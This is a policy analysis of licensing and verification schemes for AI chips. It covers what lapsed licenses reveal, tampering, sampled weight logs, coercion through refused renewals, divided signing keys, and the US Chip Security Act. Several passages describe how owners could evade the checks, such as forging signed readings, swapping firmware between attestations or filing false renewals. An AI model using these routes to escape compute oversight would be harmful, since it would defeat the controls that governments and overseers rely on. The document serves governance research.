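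Aarne and Petrie think a baseline ruleset would be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG and might have to come later. Petrie's firmware design could be ready much sooner, but it only counts clock cycles and cannot distinguish a hospital's scan reader from a training run, so an issuer could protect the hospital only by giving it longer licenses or more of them in reserve. A chip with a year of licenses in reserve would keep running through almost any outage, but it would also be worth more to a thief who stole the licenses along with it.

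## What a lapsed license proves about past use

An issuer can see that an owner has stopped requesting licenses, but not when the chip's last license runs out. A chip with stored licenses can keep working for weeks after the last request, and a chip that is switched off may never use up the clock cycles its license allows. The issuer can calculate only the latest date by which a chip in constant use would have used up its licenses. If no request has arrived by then, the issuer can start asking why.

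The aim is usually to show that something did not happen, for example that a company did not go on training a model. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that negative claims are much harder to verify than positive ones. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no equally simple way to prove it lacks one.

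### From a lapse to a conclusion

An issuer can conclude that a chip has not computed since its license expired if the chip is fail-closed and the licensing mechanism is intact. "Intact" means that the firmware is genuine, the halting action works, and nobody has reused a license or stolen the issuer's key. If the chip is fail-open, the issuer can't infer anything about later use from the lapse. If the chip slows down by 80 percent when its license expires, it could have done up to a fifth of its normal work since then.

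A lapsed license proves that a chip stopped computing only if the licensing mechanism is intact, and the owners most likely to keep computing are also the most likely to have tampered with it. Chips in a known building can be checked more directly, without relying on the license check. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a fallback for hardware whose use nobody can verify, in which inspectors have the hardware powered off and continuously check that it stays off.

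A second possible conclusion is that the chip did no more work than its licenses allowed. This also requires an accurate meter and a complete record of every license issued to the chip. Even then, it only sets an upper limit on the chip's past use. A chip that received 50 weekly licenses in a year cannot have run for more than 50 weeks, but it may have run for five, lost some of its allowance in restarts and still have the other licenses in storage.

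The ceiling is more useful when it is low. A hundred H100s with one weekly license each could do at most about a thousandth of the work in a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the issuer can rule out such a run on those chips alone. But 100,000 H100s with year-long licenses could complete about 30 such runs at their peak 16-bit speed, so their ceiling rules out almost nothing that a regulator would worry about.

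A lapsed license is no evidence that the chip did only permitted work. A company that trains a forbidden model in March and lets its licenses lapse in April leaves the same license records as one that runs a chatbot in March and closes its data center in April.

### Six explanations for silence

| What happened | Work since the licenses ran out | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip broke | None | Returning it for inspection |
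| The owner retired it | None | Showing it in storage, or proof of its destruction |
| The owner left it idle | None, and the license may not have run out | Signed counter readings that have not changed |
| Someone lost it | None, if the license check still works | Shipping or insurance records, though these prove little |
| Someone diverted it | None, if the license check still works | Its absence at an inspection |
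| Someone defeated the mechanism | Any amount | Signs of tampering, or unexplained power use |

If a diverted chip stops working, the licensing system has succeeded, even though the chip's owner has broken the rules. The dangerous case is a chip that keeps running because its owner has defeated the licensing mechanism. The issuer may not see a lapse in that case, because the owner could keep requesting licenses to avoid attention.

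### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose an issuer is responsible for 100,000 chips. In one year, 9,000 break and smugglers divert 200, and the licenses for all 9,200 lapse. These numbers are illustrative, but thousands of failures would not be surprising. Hardware problems interrupted Meta's largest Llama 3 training job at a rate of about 13 interruptions per 100 chips per year, though many of these problems would not have permanently broken a chip.

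Diversions account for 200 of the 9,200 lapses, or about 2 percent. If the issuer treated every lapse as smuggling, it would wrongly accuse the owners of 45 broken chips for every diverted chip it caught. If owners also retired 20,000 old chips, the share of lapses that are diversions would fall to 0.7 percent.

A lapse still helps inspectors decide where to look. Only 0.2 percent of all the chips are diverted, so inspectors choosing at random from the whole fleet would have to ask for about 1,500 chips to have a 95 percent chance of including a diverted one. If they chose only from lapsed chips, they would have to ask for about 140.

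Several things would change the 2 percent figure:

- **Returning broken chips.** If owners returned 95 percent of their broken chips and inspectors confirmed their identities, 450 broken chips and 200 diverted ones would remain. About 31 percent of the unexplained lapses would then be diversions. With 99 percent returned, the share would be 69 percent.
- **Comparing owners.** A company with 1,000 chips would expect about 90 to break in a year, give or take about 9. If smugglers had taken 200 of its chips, it would have about 270 lapses, which chance could not plausibly explain. But if the 200 diverted chips came from 100 companies of this size, each would have only about two extra lapses.
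- **False renewals.** If smugglers kept half of the diverted chips licensed by filing false applications, only 1.1 percent of lapses would be diversions. The issuer would also miss the chips that were still working.

Returning broken chips works only if a smuggler cannot pass off another broken chip as the missing one, so the chip's identifier has to be very hard to change. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of chip owners that would record when chips were damaged or resold. The authorities would investigate any owner who reported many chips as lost or destroyed beyond recognition.

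*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a refusal to cooperate could count as a sign of a violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. The example shows why a lapse alone should not count as a refusal. It would be much more reasonable to count it as a refusal when an owner cannot or will not return most of its lapsed chips.

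### What a renewal proves

A license renewal may provide little information about the chip. In Petrie's 2024 firmware design, an owner can apply by sending the issuer a list of chip identifiers. If the issuer signs licenses in advance, delivering them shows only that someone applied, and the chips could be broken or in another country.

In Petrie's main 2025 design, the nonces that an owner sends to the issuer are unsigned random numbers, because the blocks that generate them hold no secret key. The issuer therefore cannot tell which chip produced them, or whether any chip did. Invented nonces would be useless, since no block would accept the resulting licenses, but an owner could submit nonces from smuggled chips in place of those from broken ones. To prevent this, the chip would have to sign the nonces with a separate attestation key.

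A signed nonce shows that someone could exchange messages with a particular chip, but not when, because the owner might have saved the signed nonce for a month before sending it. The issuer could fix this by sending a nonce of its own for the chip to include in its reply.

Even a fresh signed reply doesn't show where the chip is or what work it has done. The owner passes the messages along and could relay them to a chip anywhere. A location check would have to time the reply, and some owners will resist such a check. Harack and colleagues note that armed forces that rely on AI chips will not want a rival to learn where all their chips are.

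### Signed counter readings

The simplest addition is for the chip to sign its meter readings and send them with each renewal request. The issuer could then estimate actual use rather than know only its upper limit. If a chip has received 50 weekly licenses but its signed cycle count is equivalent to 11 weeks of use, the issuer knows that it ran for about 11 weeks, as long as the counter is accurate and keeps its total through restarts. Petrie and Aarne also suggest usage reports to address stockpiling.

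Signed readings could also help an honest owner explain a lapse. In Petrie's firmware design, a chip without a license still starts up and sends an error message, so it could presumably send a reading too. Two readings a month apart with the same total would show that the chip had done no metered work in between. Such readings are much better evidence of idleness than silence, but a broken chip can't provide them, and an owner who has extracted the chip's signing key can forge them.

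For rented chips, the issuer could compare the readings with the cloud provider's records. Avellar and Grunewald describe audits of allocation logs, bills and usage data that would estimate each customer's computing with a simple formula:

Operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

A customer that used 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 percent utilization would have performed about 10<sup>24</sup> 16-bit operations. License records would give only the maximum possible, about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Avellar and Grunewald add that providers would need to share information, because a customer could split its work among several of them.

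### Tamper-evident cases and inspection

Signed readings, like the license check, depend on an intact mechanism, and inspections can test whether it is intact. Shavit argues that most attacks on a chip's hardware leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. An inspector would check the serial number, the logs and the packaging, either at the data center or at a neutral site.

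Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident cases would probably be quicker to build than cases that disable the chip. They suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. Attackers can apparently break some Cold War seals, but it would be hard to do this unnoticed on a large fraction of a data center's chips.

They also describe a case that protects the chip's signing key. The chip would derive the key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall of the case. An attacker who cut the mesh to open the case would change these properties, so the chip could no longer derive the key or sign anything. However, deriving the key might take seconds, and some attacks are faster.

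Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone would investigate any accelerator that missed one. A signed renewal request could serve the same purpose. But as in the 100,000-chip example, most missing signals would come from broken chips.

### Renewal that depends on past compliance

An issuer can also ask for evidence of how the chips were used. Petrie and Aarne propose that an owner receive the next license only after auditors have evidence that recent use followed the rules. This evidence could come from software that records the code and data loaded onto the chips, with the records signed by protected parts of the processors. This might not require new hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly proposes that authorities approve or deny renewals based on compliance with safety protocols.

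Each renewal would then show that auditors had accepted the owner's account of the previous period, but the period before a lapse would remain unchecked. With weekly licenses and one in reserve, an owner could break the rules for up to two weeks and never apply for another license. In that time, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could complete about half of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run.

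Conditional renewal would still make a lapse more informative. A company whose chips had broken could hand over its records for the final two weeks if it had stored them off the chips, while a company that had trained a forbidden model would have to withhold or falsify its records.

The evidence has weaknesses. Petrie and Aarne doubt that the software would withstand tampering by a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access. The logs may also reveal trade secrets, so Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators could receive them after a delay, or that owners could keep them locally in case of an incident, like an airplane's flight recorder.

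Petrie's 2025 paper raises another possibility for future research, a tamper-resistant audit log in which each security block would sign a record of the computations it had allowed. Signing requires a secret key, which the main design avoids. The records would also reveal very little about the work. A block that adds numbers could record how many it had added, but not whether they belonged to a chatbot or a weapons simulation. The paper also suggests licenses valid only for particular models or approved workloads, but doesn't explain how the blocks would recognize them.

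### Sampled records of training

Shavit's 2023 proposal would check more directly what a chip has been used for. It relies on the fact that a chip training a large model holds in its memory part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip and saves a copy of these weights to storage that the owner controls. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in false weights just beforehand.
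2. The firmware computes a hash of the copy. It either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. In the second version, the chip can't resume work until the server acknowledges the hash.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints of the whole model.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the owner has to supply a transcript that accounts for each hash they find.
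5. On a small cluster that both sides trust, they repeat selected segments of the training to check that the transcript leads to the recorded weights.

The acknowledgment in step 2 works much like a chip license with a very short reserve. It also matters for lapsed chips, because hashes stored only on a chip are lost if the chip goes missing, while the server would still have evidence of what the chip had been training.

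Inspectors would need to sample few chips to catch a very large training run. Shavit considers a year-long run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would need about 4,000 H100s working at full speed, or 4 percent of a stock of 100,000. If each chip saves its weights about once every ten days, there is a 95 percent chance it has done so at least once in the past 30 days. Each chip inspected therefore has a 3.8 percent chance of revealing the run, and inspecting about 60 chips a year gives a 90 percent chance of catching it. A run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would require about 770 inspections for the same chance.

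These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because a copy of the weights is incriminating only after the run has passed the limit. They also hold only if inspectors can tell a real transcript from a false one. Researchers had already fooled earlier methods of checking transcripts, and Shavit left a secure and efficient method to future work. He also had no reliable way to distinguish training from other work, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

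The 2025 proposals kept much of this design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that logging weights on chips would take one to five years to develop. It adds a test of whether a model has memorized the data it supposedly saw just before each checkpoint. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* separates checking that declared work happened as claimed from checking that there was no undeclared work.

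Chip licenses could help inspectors limit how much work a data center could have hidden. If its licenses allow 100 units of work and inspectors have confirmed 95 units of declared work, it can have hidden at most five. A license that counts clock cycles would allow much more hidden work, because ordinary work uses only a fraction of the operations available in each cycle. Few proposals combine offline licensing with rerunning declared work. Of the eight that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, three include offline licensing, and only one of those, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also includes rerunning.

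Research in 2026 has addressed both halves of the problem:

- **Declared training.** Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, certify a training run using quick tests of the model's behavior and occasional demands to repeat part of the training. Their method can also show whether particular data was in the training set. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that most concern regulators.
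- **Network traffic.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster. Inspectors could compare the record with the declared work, but would need some other way to decide whether that work was permitted.
- **Power.** Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a power measurement would fail to exclude. For A100s, the worst case was 116 percent of the declared capacity. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under matching conditions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent in the most favorable case.

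The power results weaken the case for using a building's electricity meter as the main check on a chip's own readings. Even with the best figure, the operator of a data center with 100,000 chips could hide the work of about 5,900 of them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses more detailed measurements, taken from recordings of the current supplied to Nvidia H200s. Some of the recordings include training hidden within supposedly ordinary use of a finished model.

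### Between one renewal and the next

If a chip attests to its firmware only at start-up and then runs for three months without a restart, the issuer learns nothing new in that time. Weekly renewal with attestation would give the issuer about 13 attestations instead of one, and an owner who stopped providing them would lose the use of the chip.

Frequent statements still leave gaps. An owner who found a way to load other firmware could run it for six days and restore the genuine version on the seventh. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* offers several remedies. The chip could have an irreversible counter that rises with every clock cycle it runs without properly signed firmware. Inspectors could also demand attestation at random times and give the owner too little time to swap the firmware. The counter suits air-gapped data centers better because inspectors can read it at their next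 visit.

None of this helps with chips outside the system. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners, so hundreds of thousands of chips or more may have no known owner. Unless these chips receive firmware that requires a license, they will keep running without one, and the issuer will have no lapse to investigate.

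## Who can refuse renewal, and the risk of coercion

An issuer that can stop a smuggler by refusing to renew a license could also pressure a lawful owner by threatening to do the same. How serious this risk is depends on who holds the signing key. Petrie leaves that question out of his 2025 paper, though he mentions domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible holders.

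### The coercion argument

The argument that chip licenses allow coercion has three premises:

1. The owner depends on the chips.
2. The issuer can withhold renewal at little cost to itself.
3. The owner cannot find a substitute before its licenses run out.

If all three are true, the issuer can credibly threaten to withhold renewal, and the owner has a strong reason to give in. The issuer might not have to state the threat. A government that ran its tax system on licensed chips would probably think about the next renewal before opposing the issuer in a trade dispute.

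There is no record of refused chip licenses, because the designs exist only on paper. The closest evidence on the risk of coercion comes from suppliers of other products.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy runs India's third-biggest refinery and about 6,600 filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it, and on July 18, 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara in a new round of sanctions against Russia. Microsoft then suspended its services to the company, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Employees lost access to their official email and company data.

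After Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, Nayara complained that it had acquired Microsoft's products under "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). S&P Global reported that Nayara also objected that Microsoft had acted only on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, so that its staff could communicate, and petitioned the Delhi High Court, alleging breach of contract. The court issued notice on a Monday, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing (dates are from Nayara's account in WorldECR, 2025). The court apparently never had to rule on whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the services. According to ThePrint, it allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

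Microsoft's cutoff of Nayara resembles a refused chip license in that a foreign supplier withdrew a product the customer had paid for after a government elsewhere changed its rules. But a refused license would stop the hardware itself, whereas Nayara could replace its email within days and its refinery did not need Microsoft's permission to run. The refinery did reduce its output, which Hydrocarbon Processing attributes to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

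A chip owner could also have less legal recourse than Nayara had. Microsoft does business in India and had a contract with Nayara, so an Indian court had some power over it. The same court would have much less power over a foreign regulator that refused to sign a license.

### ASML's machines in Taiwan

The Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC uses to manufacture the most advanced chips. In May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* reported that both companies had ways to disable the machines if China invaded. Its unnamed sources said ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely. Neither company commented, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Assured Of Remote Kill Switch For Advanced Chip Making Machines*, so the evidence for this ability is weaker than in the Nayara case.

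If the report is right, a supplier can disable equipment in another country after selling it, as the issuer of a chip license could. But ASML would be keeping the machines from an invader, apparently with their owner's cooperation, whereas refusing a license would work against the owner.

The method is different too. An invader could presumably block a remote command by cutting the connection first. Evertiq's *ASML* points out that blocking the command might not matter, because the machines need many technicians and would stop working if they left Taiwan. That dependence is closer to an expiring license, since the machines would stop without anyone sending a command.

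### How well the premises hold

Owners would depend little on licensed chips at first, because nearly all the world's AI chips would still run without a license when licensing began. Their dependence would grow as they replaced those chips with licensed ones. It would also vary with the work. A month-long stoppage would delay a developer's training run by a month, but it might do much more harm to a hospital or an army.

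Withholding a signature takes no real effort, but the owner might then buy its next chips elsewhere, as might any other customer who heard about the refusal, and the owner's government might retaliate. A manufacturer that issued the licenses would have reason to be cautious because it would lose those sales itself. A regulator would have less reason, since it would gain the leverage while the manufacturer lost the sales. The assumption that an issuer can refuse renewal with little harm to itself is therefore most plausible when the issuer is a state and the owner's country is too small to retaliate.

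The premise about substitutes is the strongest. With weekly licenses and one in reserve, an owner has at most two weeks to find other chips. That was enough time for Nayara to find another email provider, but nobody could replace 100,000 AI chips that quickly. Building an independent supply would take far longer, and Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. Renting chips abroad would help only if a different issuer licensed them.

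Together, the premises imply that the issuer could credibly threaten a small country with many licensed chips and few alternatives. The argument is much weaker for a major power. Even a small country might refuse to give in if it expected the issuer to make another demand at the next renewal.

#### Is silence easier than a shutdown?

An issuer can refuse a renewal without announcing it, and can blame a delay or a technical fault. Refusing also doesn't require a command that the world would recognize as an attack. Officials could therefore be more willing to refuse a license than to openly shut down a foreign data center.

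An issuer could not pass off a refusal as an oversight for long. If it automatically renews 100,000 licenses a day, it cannot plausibly forget one country's chips, because someone has to change a setting to exclude them. The owner can also publish its unanswered requests. Nayara took its dispute to court and the press within days. Silence would therefore be most useful against a single owner, for a short time, or against an owner who was afraid to complain.

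Expiry has a more lasting effect on bargaining. Chips with expiring licenses stop unless the issuer and owner agree, so the owner is under more pressure to settle than if the chips kept running until the issuer sent an off command. The issuer's threat to stop the chips is also easier to believe, because the issuer can carry it out by doing nothing.

### The case for having the power

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* proposes automatic renewal under normal conditions. The issuer would refuse renewal if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, was linked to a barred person or organization, or fell under new export controls. It could also refuse renewals to halt training runs above an agreed size.

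The ability to refuse renewal would matter most in an emergency. In Petrie's example, a leading laboratory discovers that a common method of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Without chip licenses, governments that wanted to stop such work would have to raid every data center that could do it or persuade its operator to stop, including in countries that denied there was a problem.

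A state that left an agreement on chip licensing would lose the use of its licensed chips as their allowances ran out. Arms control has lacked such a tool. When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, other states could respond with sanctions and diplomacy but had no way to switch off its reactors.

This is a serious benefit if the danger is real and the signers recognize it in time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that its plan depends on political will, international cooperation and technical safeguards that do not yet exist. It also leaves open whether the issuer would be a national regulator or a treaty body, which greatly affects the risk of coercion.

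Refusing licenses for stolen chips is simpler to justify, because the rightful owner loses nothing when the thief's license runs out. Aarne and Petrie argue that reporting requirements would do little in this case, because the people most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to care about sanctions.

Refusing to license chips could also help enforce agreements between states. A government might claim to have lost a shipment of chips after moving them to a secret data center. The signers could refuse to license those chips without having to determine whether the claim was true. The chips would then not run in the secret data center, and a government that had really lost them would give up nothing.

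### The case against

Aarne and Petrie distinguish between a ruleset, which restricts all users of chips equally and predictably, and discretionary enforcement, which lets an authority restrict particular users' chips more or less as it likes. A license that the issuer can freely refuse is a form of discretionary enforcement.

The main danger for a foreign owner is depending on a state where it has no vote and perhaps no right to sue. A domestic owner has those protections, but its government has more reasons to interfere in its affairs. Aarne and Petrie warn that if devices needed a license from the government of the country where they operate, that government would gain substantially more power over individual users. It could refuse licenses to a media company that criticized it, or to an AI company that competed with one it favored.

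Governments can already seize computers or cut off their electricity, so licensing would not give them an entirely new power within their own borders. But a seizure usually requires police officers and some legal basis, and it happens in front of witnesses. Refusing to renew a license might require only an instruction to the issuer.

The reasons for refusal could also expand. Only one of the three grounds in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the chip's location, is a fact about the chip. The other two depend on export controls and lists of barred organizations, which governments can change whenever they like. Such changes can have far-reaching effects, as in the Nayara case, where sanctions on Russia's energy sector interrupted an Indian company's email.

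Aarne and Petrie would limit any agreement to genuine threats to international security and write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. They would also keep the enforcement mechanisms off personal devices. These limits seem most useful against abuse within a country, since its courts can enforce them. A foreign chip owner would have to trust those courts to protect it too.

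A bloc that builds the processor that checks licenses for a rival's chips may be able to restrict those chips without refusing to renew a license. It could plant flaws in the license mechanism and exploit them later. Aarne and Petrie therefore reject having rival blocs build this processor for each other, though they consider the same arrangement for the chips' tamper-proof enclosures.

### Dividing the signing key

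If any *k* of *n* key holders can sign a valid license, blocking a renewal takes refusals from *n* − *k* + 1 of them, because that leaves only *k* − 1 willing to sign.

| Quorum | Holders needed to issue | Holders needed to block | What one holder can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-3 | 1 | 3 | License any chip |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | Block any chip |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | Neither |

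With *n* holders, the number needed to issue a license and the number needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1. For a fixed number of holders, making it harder to issue licenses improperly therefore makes it easier to refuse them improperly. A 3-of-3 quorum best protects against a holder who wants to license smuggled chips or whose key has been stolen, but it also lets any single holder block licenses for everyone's chips.

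Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 raises, from two to three, both the number of holders needed to approve a renewal and the number needed to block one. If each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to block a particular owner, the chance that enough of them do to prevent renewal is 27 percent with 3-of-3, 2.8 percent with 2-of-3 and 0.9 percent with 3-of-5.

These figures depend on the holders deciding independently. If three of the five are allies who always vote together, the chance of a block rises from 0.9 percent to 10 percent, the same as with a single issuer. The allies could also license their own chips at will. A quorum of a manufacturer, its regulator and an auditor, all in the same country, would offer little protection against that country's government.

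If renewing a license requires signatures from two of three keyholders, any two can block renewal for the third. If the United States, China and the European Union held the keys, each would have to worry about an agreement between the other two. Requiring all three signatures would prevent any two from outvoting the third, but each would then need permission from both rivals to keep its own chips running.

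#### A veto over rules and a veto over licenses

Aarne and Petrie want every major state or bloc to approve changes to the flexHEG rules so that no group can impose rules for its own political ends. Otherwise, a majority might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or force a leading AI developer to share its technology.

They write that a major state would want enough votes to block new rules alone. That takes at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes, one more than the minimum they give. In a 3-of-5 system, if a state has two votes, the others have three, which is enough to pass a rule without it.

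When a state vetoes a license renewal, an owner loses the use of its chips, whereas a veto of a new rule leaves owners with the freedom they already had. If every state must consent, the most cautious or most hostile state decides whether a license is renewed, while the state most tolerant of risk decides whether a new restriction passes.

A license veto also makes it easier for a state to target a rival. If a state blocks an extension of old firmware, it may lock its own chips too, but it can refuse licenses for a rival's chips while still approving licenses for its own.

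For licenses, Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a signature from any one of a set of major states could be enough. Disabling a chip would then require all of those states to refuse, so owners would have strong protection against coercion as long as at least one state was willing to help them. A company that had angered its own government could get a license from abroad, though its government could still seize its chips.

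Letting each signer issue licenses on its own makes a pause very hard to enforce, because any signer could license its own chips during the pause or sell licenses to smugglers. The arrangement would still be useful against a group that every major state considered dangerous.

### When leverage is the aim

Some proposals treat the power to pressure other states as an advantage. Aarne and Petrie discuss two kinds of promise that a state leading in AI might make to its rivals.

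Aarne and Petrie use "sovereignty guarantee" to mean a promise that the leader's AI development will not threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The term does not refer to a promise that a state's chips will keep running. The leader could keep its technological advantage as long as it did not develop or deploy certain weapons. Checking this would be extremely hard, because the threatening technology might be one that nobody had foreseen. A thorough check could require monitoring the leader's entire research system.

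A balance-of-power guarantee goes further and prevents any state from getting too far ahead. One way to provide it is a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing licenses. Aarne and Petrie want the veto to give lagging states enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, but do not expect states to use it regularly. They compare it to a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in which states threaten sabotage to deter one another from seeking dominance in AI, but call the veto "less explosive".

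Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees and lagging states to press for a balance of power while they still have military and economic strength to bargain with. A mutual veto would be better for a lagging state than a promise, because a veto would not depend on the leading state's continued goodwill.

A mutual veto deters abuse only if every bloc has about the same amount to lose. A state with a large stock of unlicensed chips, or a secret way around the license check, could block its rivals' renewals and survive their retaliation. Smaller states would probably have no veto, although Aarne and Petrie suggest that a group of them could share one.

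Using the veto too aggressively could also destroy the agreement. Aarne and Petrie model a state's decision to leave by setting the value of staying at 1. Leaving first is then worth

*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*

where *W* is the value of winning the AI race, *d* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *p* is the chance that the first state to leave wins if it doesn't. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as zero. If *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 percent, states should stay as long as *p* is below about 74 percent.

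If *p* is 60 percent, leaving is worth 0.81, so a state does better by staying. But if other states used their vetoes to extract concessions that reduced the value of staying to 0.8, it would do slightly better by leaving. The real advantage of staying may be smaller, because states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes the race less frightening than the model assumes.

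Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting a veto over AI development as legitimate, since the consequences could affect all of humanity. They think this would be more feasible if the veto covered only research and development, which would also make the threat of a veto much less useful for coercion.

### Limiting the power to refuse

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an early account of flexHEG, mentions another way to limit a license's scope, which is to require it only for computations in a certain size range. An issuer could then delay a large training run but not interfere with smaller work. Petrie's firmware design cannot limit a license this way because it only counts clock cycles.

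#### Fixed rules

The rules could require an issuer to renew every license unless a published condition for refusal applied, such as a theft report or a missing location check. Computers could apply most conditions automatically, which would leave officials fewer chances to bargain over a renewal.

How well fixed conditions for refusing renewal protect against coercion depends on who can change them. If the rule is to refuse anyone on a sanctions list, a government that controls the list can deny renewal to whomever it chooses by adding them, without changing the rule. Requiring several states to approve each new condition would help, but it would slow responses to new dangers.

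Fixed rules also don't cover some dangers well. Aarne and Petrie point out that searching a computer system for vulnerabilities looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. An outside party could judge the user's purpose, but it would then have the discretionary power that the rules were meant to remove.

One proposed partial solution is to make chips work only near an authorized server. The server's owner can choose where chips work but cannot disable one company's chips while leaving others in the same place running. This protects domestic critics better than it protects foreign countries, since the owner could still shut off a whole region.

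#### Licenses in escrow

An issuer could sign long-lasting licenses in advance and leave them in escrow with a neutral party, such as a court in a third country. The neutral party would release them if the issuer stopped renewing without a valid reason. This addresses the coercion argument more directly than a larger quorum does, because the issuer would have to justify stopping the chips and could no longer do so just by failing to renew.

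Escrow fits the firmware design fairly well. Escrowed licenses would need higher numbers than the regular ones, and the issuer would have to replace them periodically as the regular numbers caught up.

Nobody can sign licenses in advance in Petrie's main 2025 design, so a neutral party could not hold pre-signed licenses. It would need a signing key instead, which would make it a second issuer. It could then license any chip that accepted the key, including stolen chips, so the neutral party's security would matter as much as the original issuer's.

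#### Appeals

A right to appeal is of little use if the chips stop before anyone hears the case. If appeals take 60 days and licenses last a week, an owner needs nine licenses in reserve to be sure of outlasting an appeal. That reserve would also let an owner who was rightly refused keep working for up to 70 days. With 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 70 days is enough for two training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each.

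A better arrangement would let the appeals body order short temporary licenses while it considered the case, with conditions such as allowing inspectors into the data center. The appeals body would need either its own key or a way to compel the issuer to sign, which a national court could not easily do if the issuer were a foreign government.

Appeals also conflict with the emergency pause that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes, since a pause delayed 60 days for a hearing might come too late. Treating general and selective refusals differently could resolve this conflict. The issuer could stop all large-scale training, including in its own country, and hear objections afterward. It would have to give reasons and allow an appeal before refusing only a particular owner, unless the chips' rightful owner had reported them stolen. A state that used a general pause to bully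 one country would also harm itself, because its own developers would have to stop too.

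## What lawmakers and chipmakers have accepted

In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing a law that would require companies to check where exported AI chips are. The law would not require a way to disable the chips. Nvidia had begun to demand location checks from some foreign customers, but it had publicly rejected any feature that would let someone else disable a GPU.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

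Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on May 15, 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill directs the Department of Commerce to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern, such as China.

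Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. In that version, the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits also qualify. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, also lists as options sworn statements from companies and a system in which each chip reports its position when it connects. Commerce would decide which of these to require, so exporters might be able to comply without changing their chips.

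Commerce could not easily use the first stage of the law to require chip licenses. The committee's text limits that stage to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, and nobody has yet built a working chip license for AI accelerators. The requirement also applies only to chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country, so even a stronger mechanism under this law would not reach chips in American data centers and could not enforce a general pause on AI development.

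The committee gave Commerce more time than the original bill did:

| Step for Commerce | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Require reports of possible diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Require the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

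If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first mechanisms might not be mandatory until December 2027, and stronger ones not until December 2030. Commerce could act before the deadlines. Rehman, who has no legal background, assumes that industry pressure caused the delays.

Rehman also complains that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The text leaves this gap, although Commerce could presumably ask for short-notice visits when it writes the detailed rules.

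#### What happens when a chip cannot be verified

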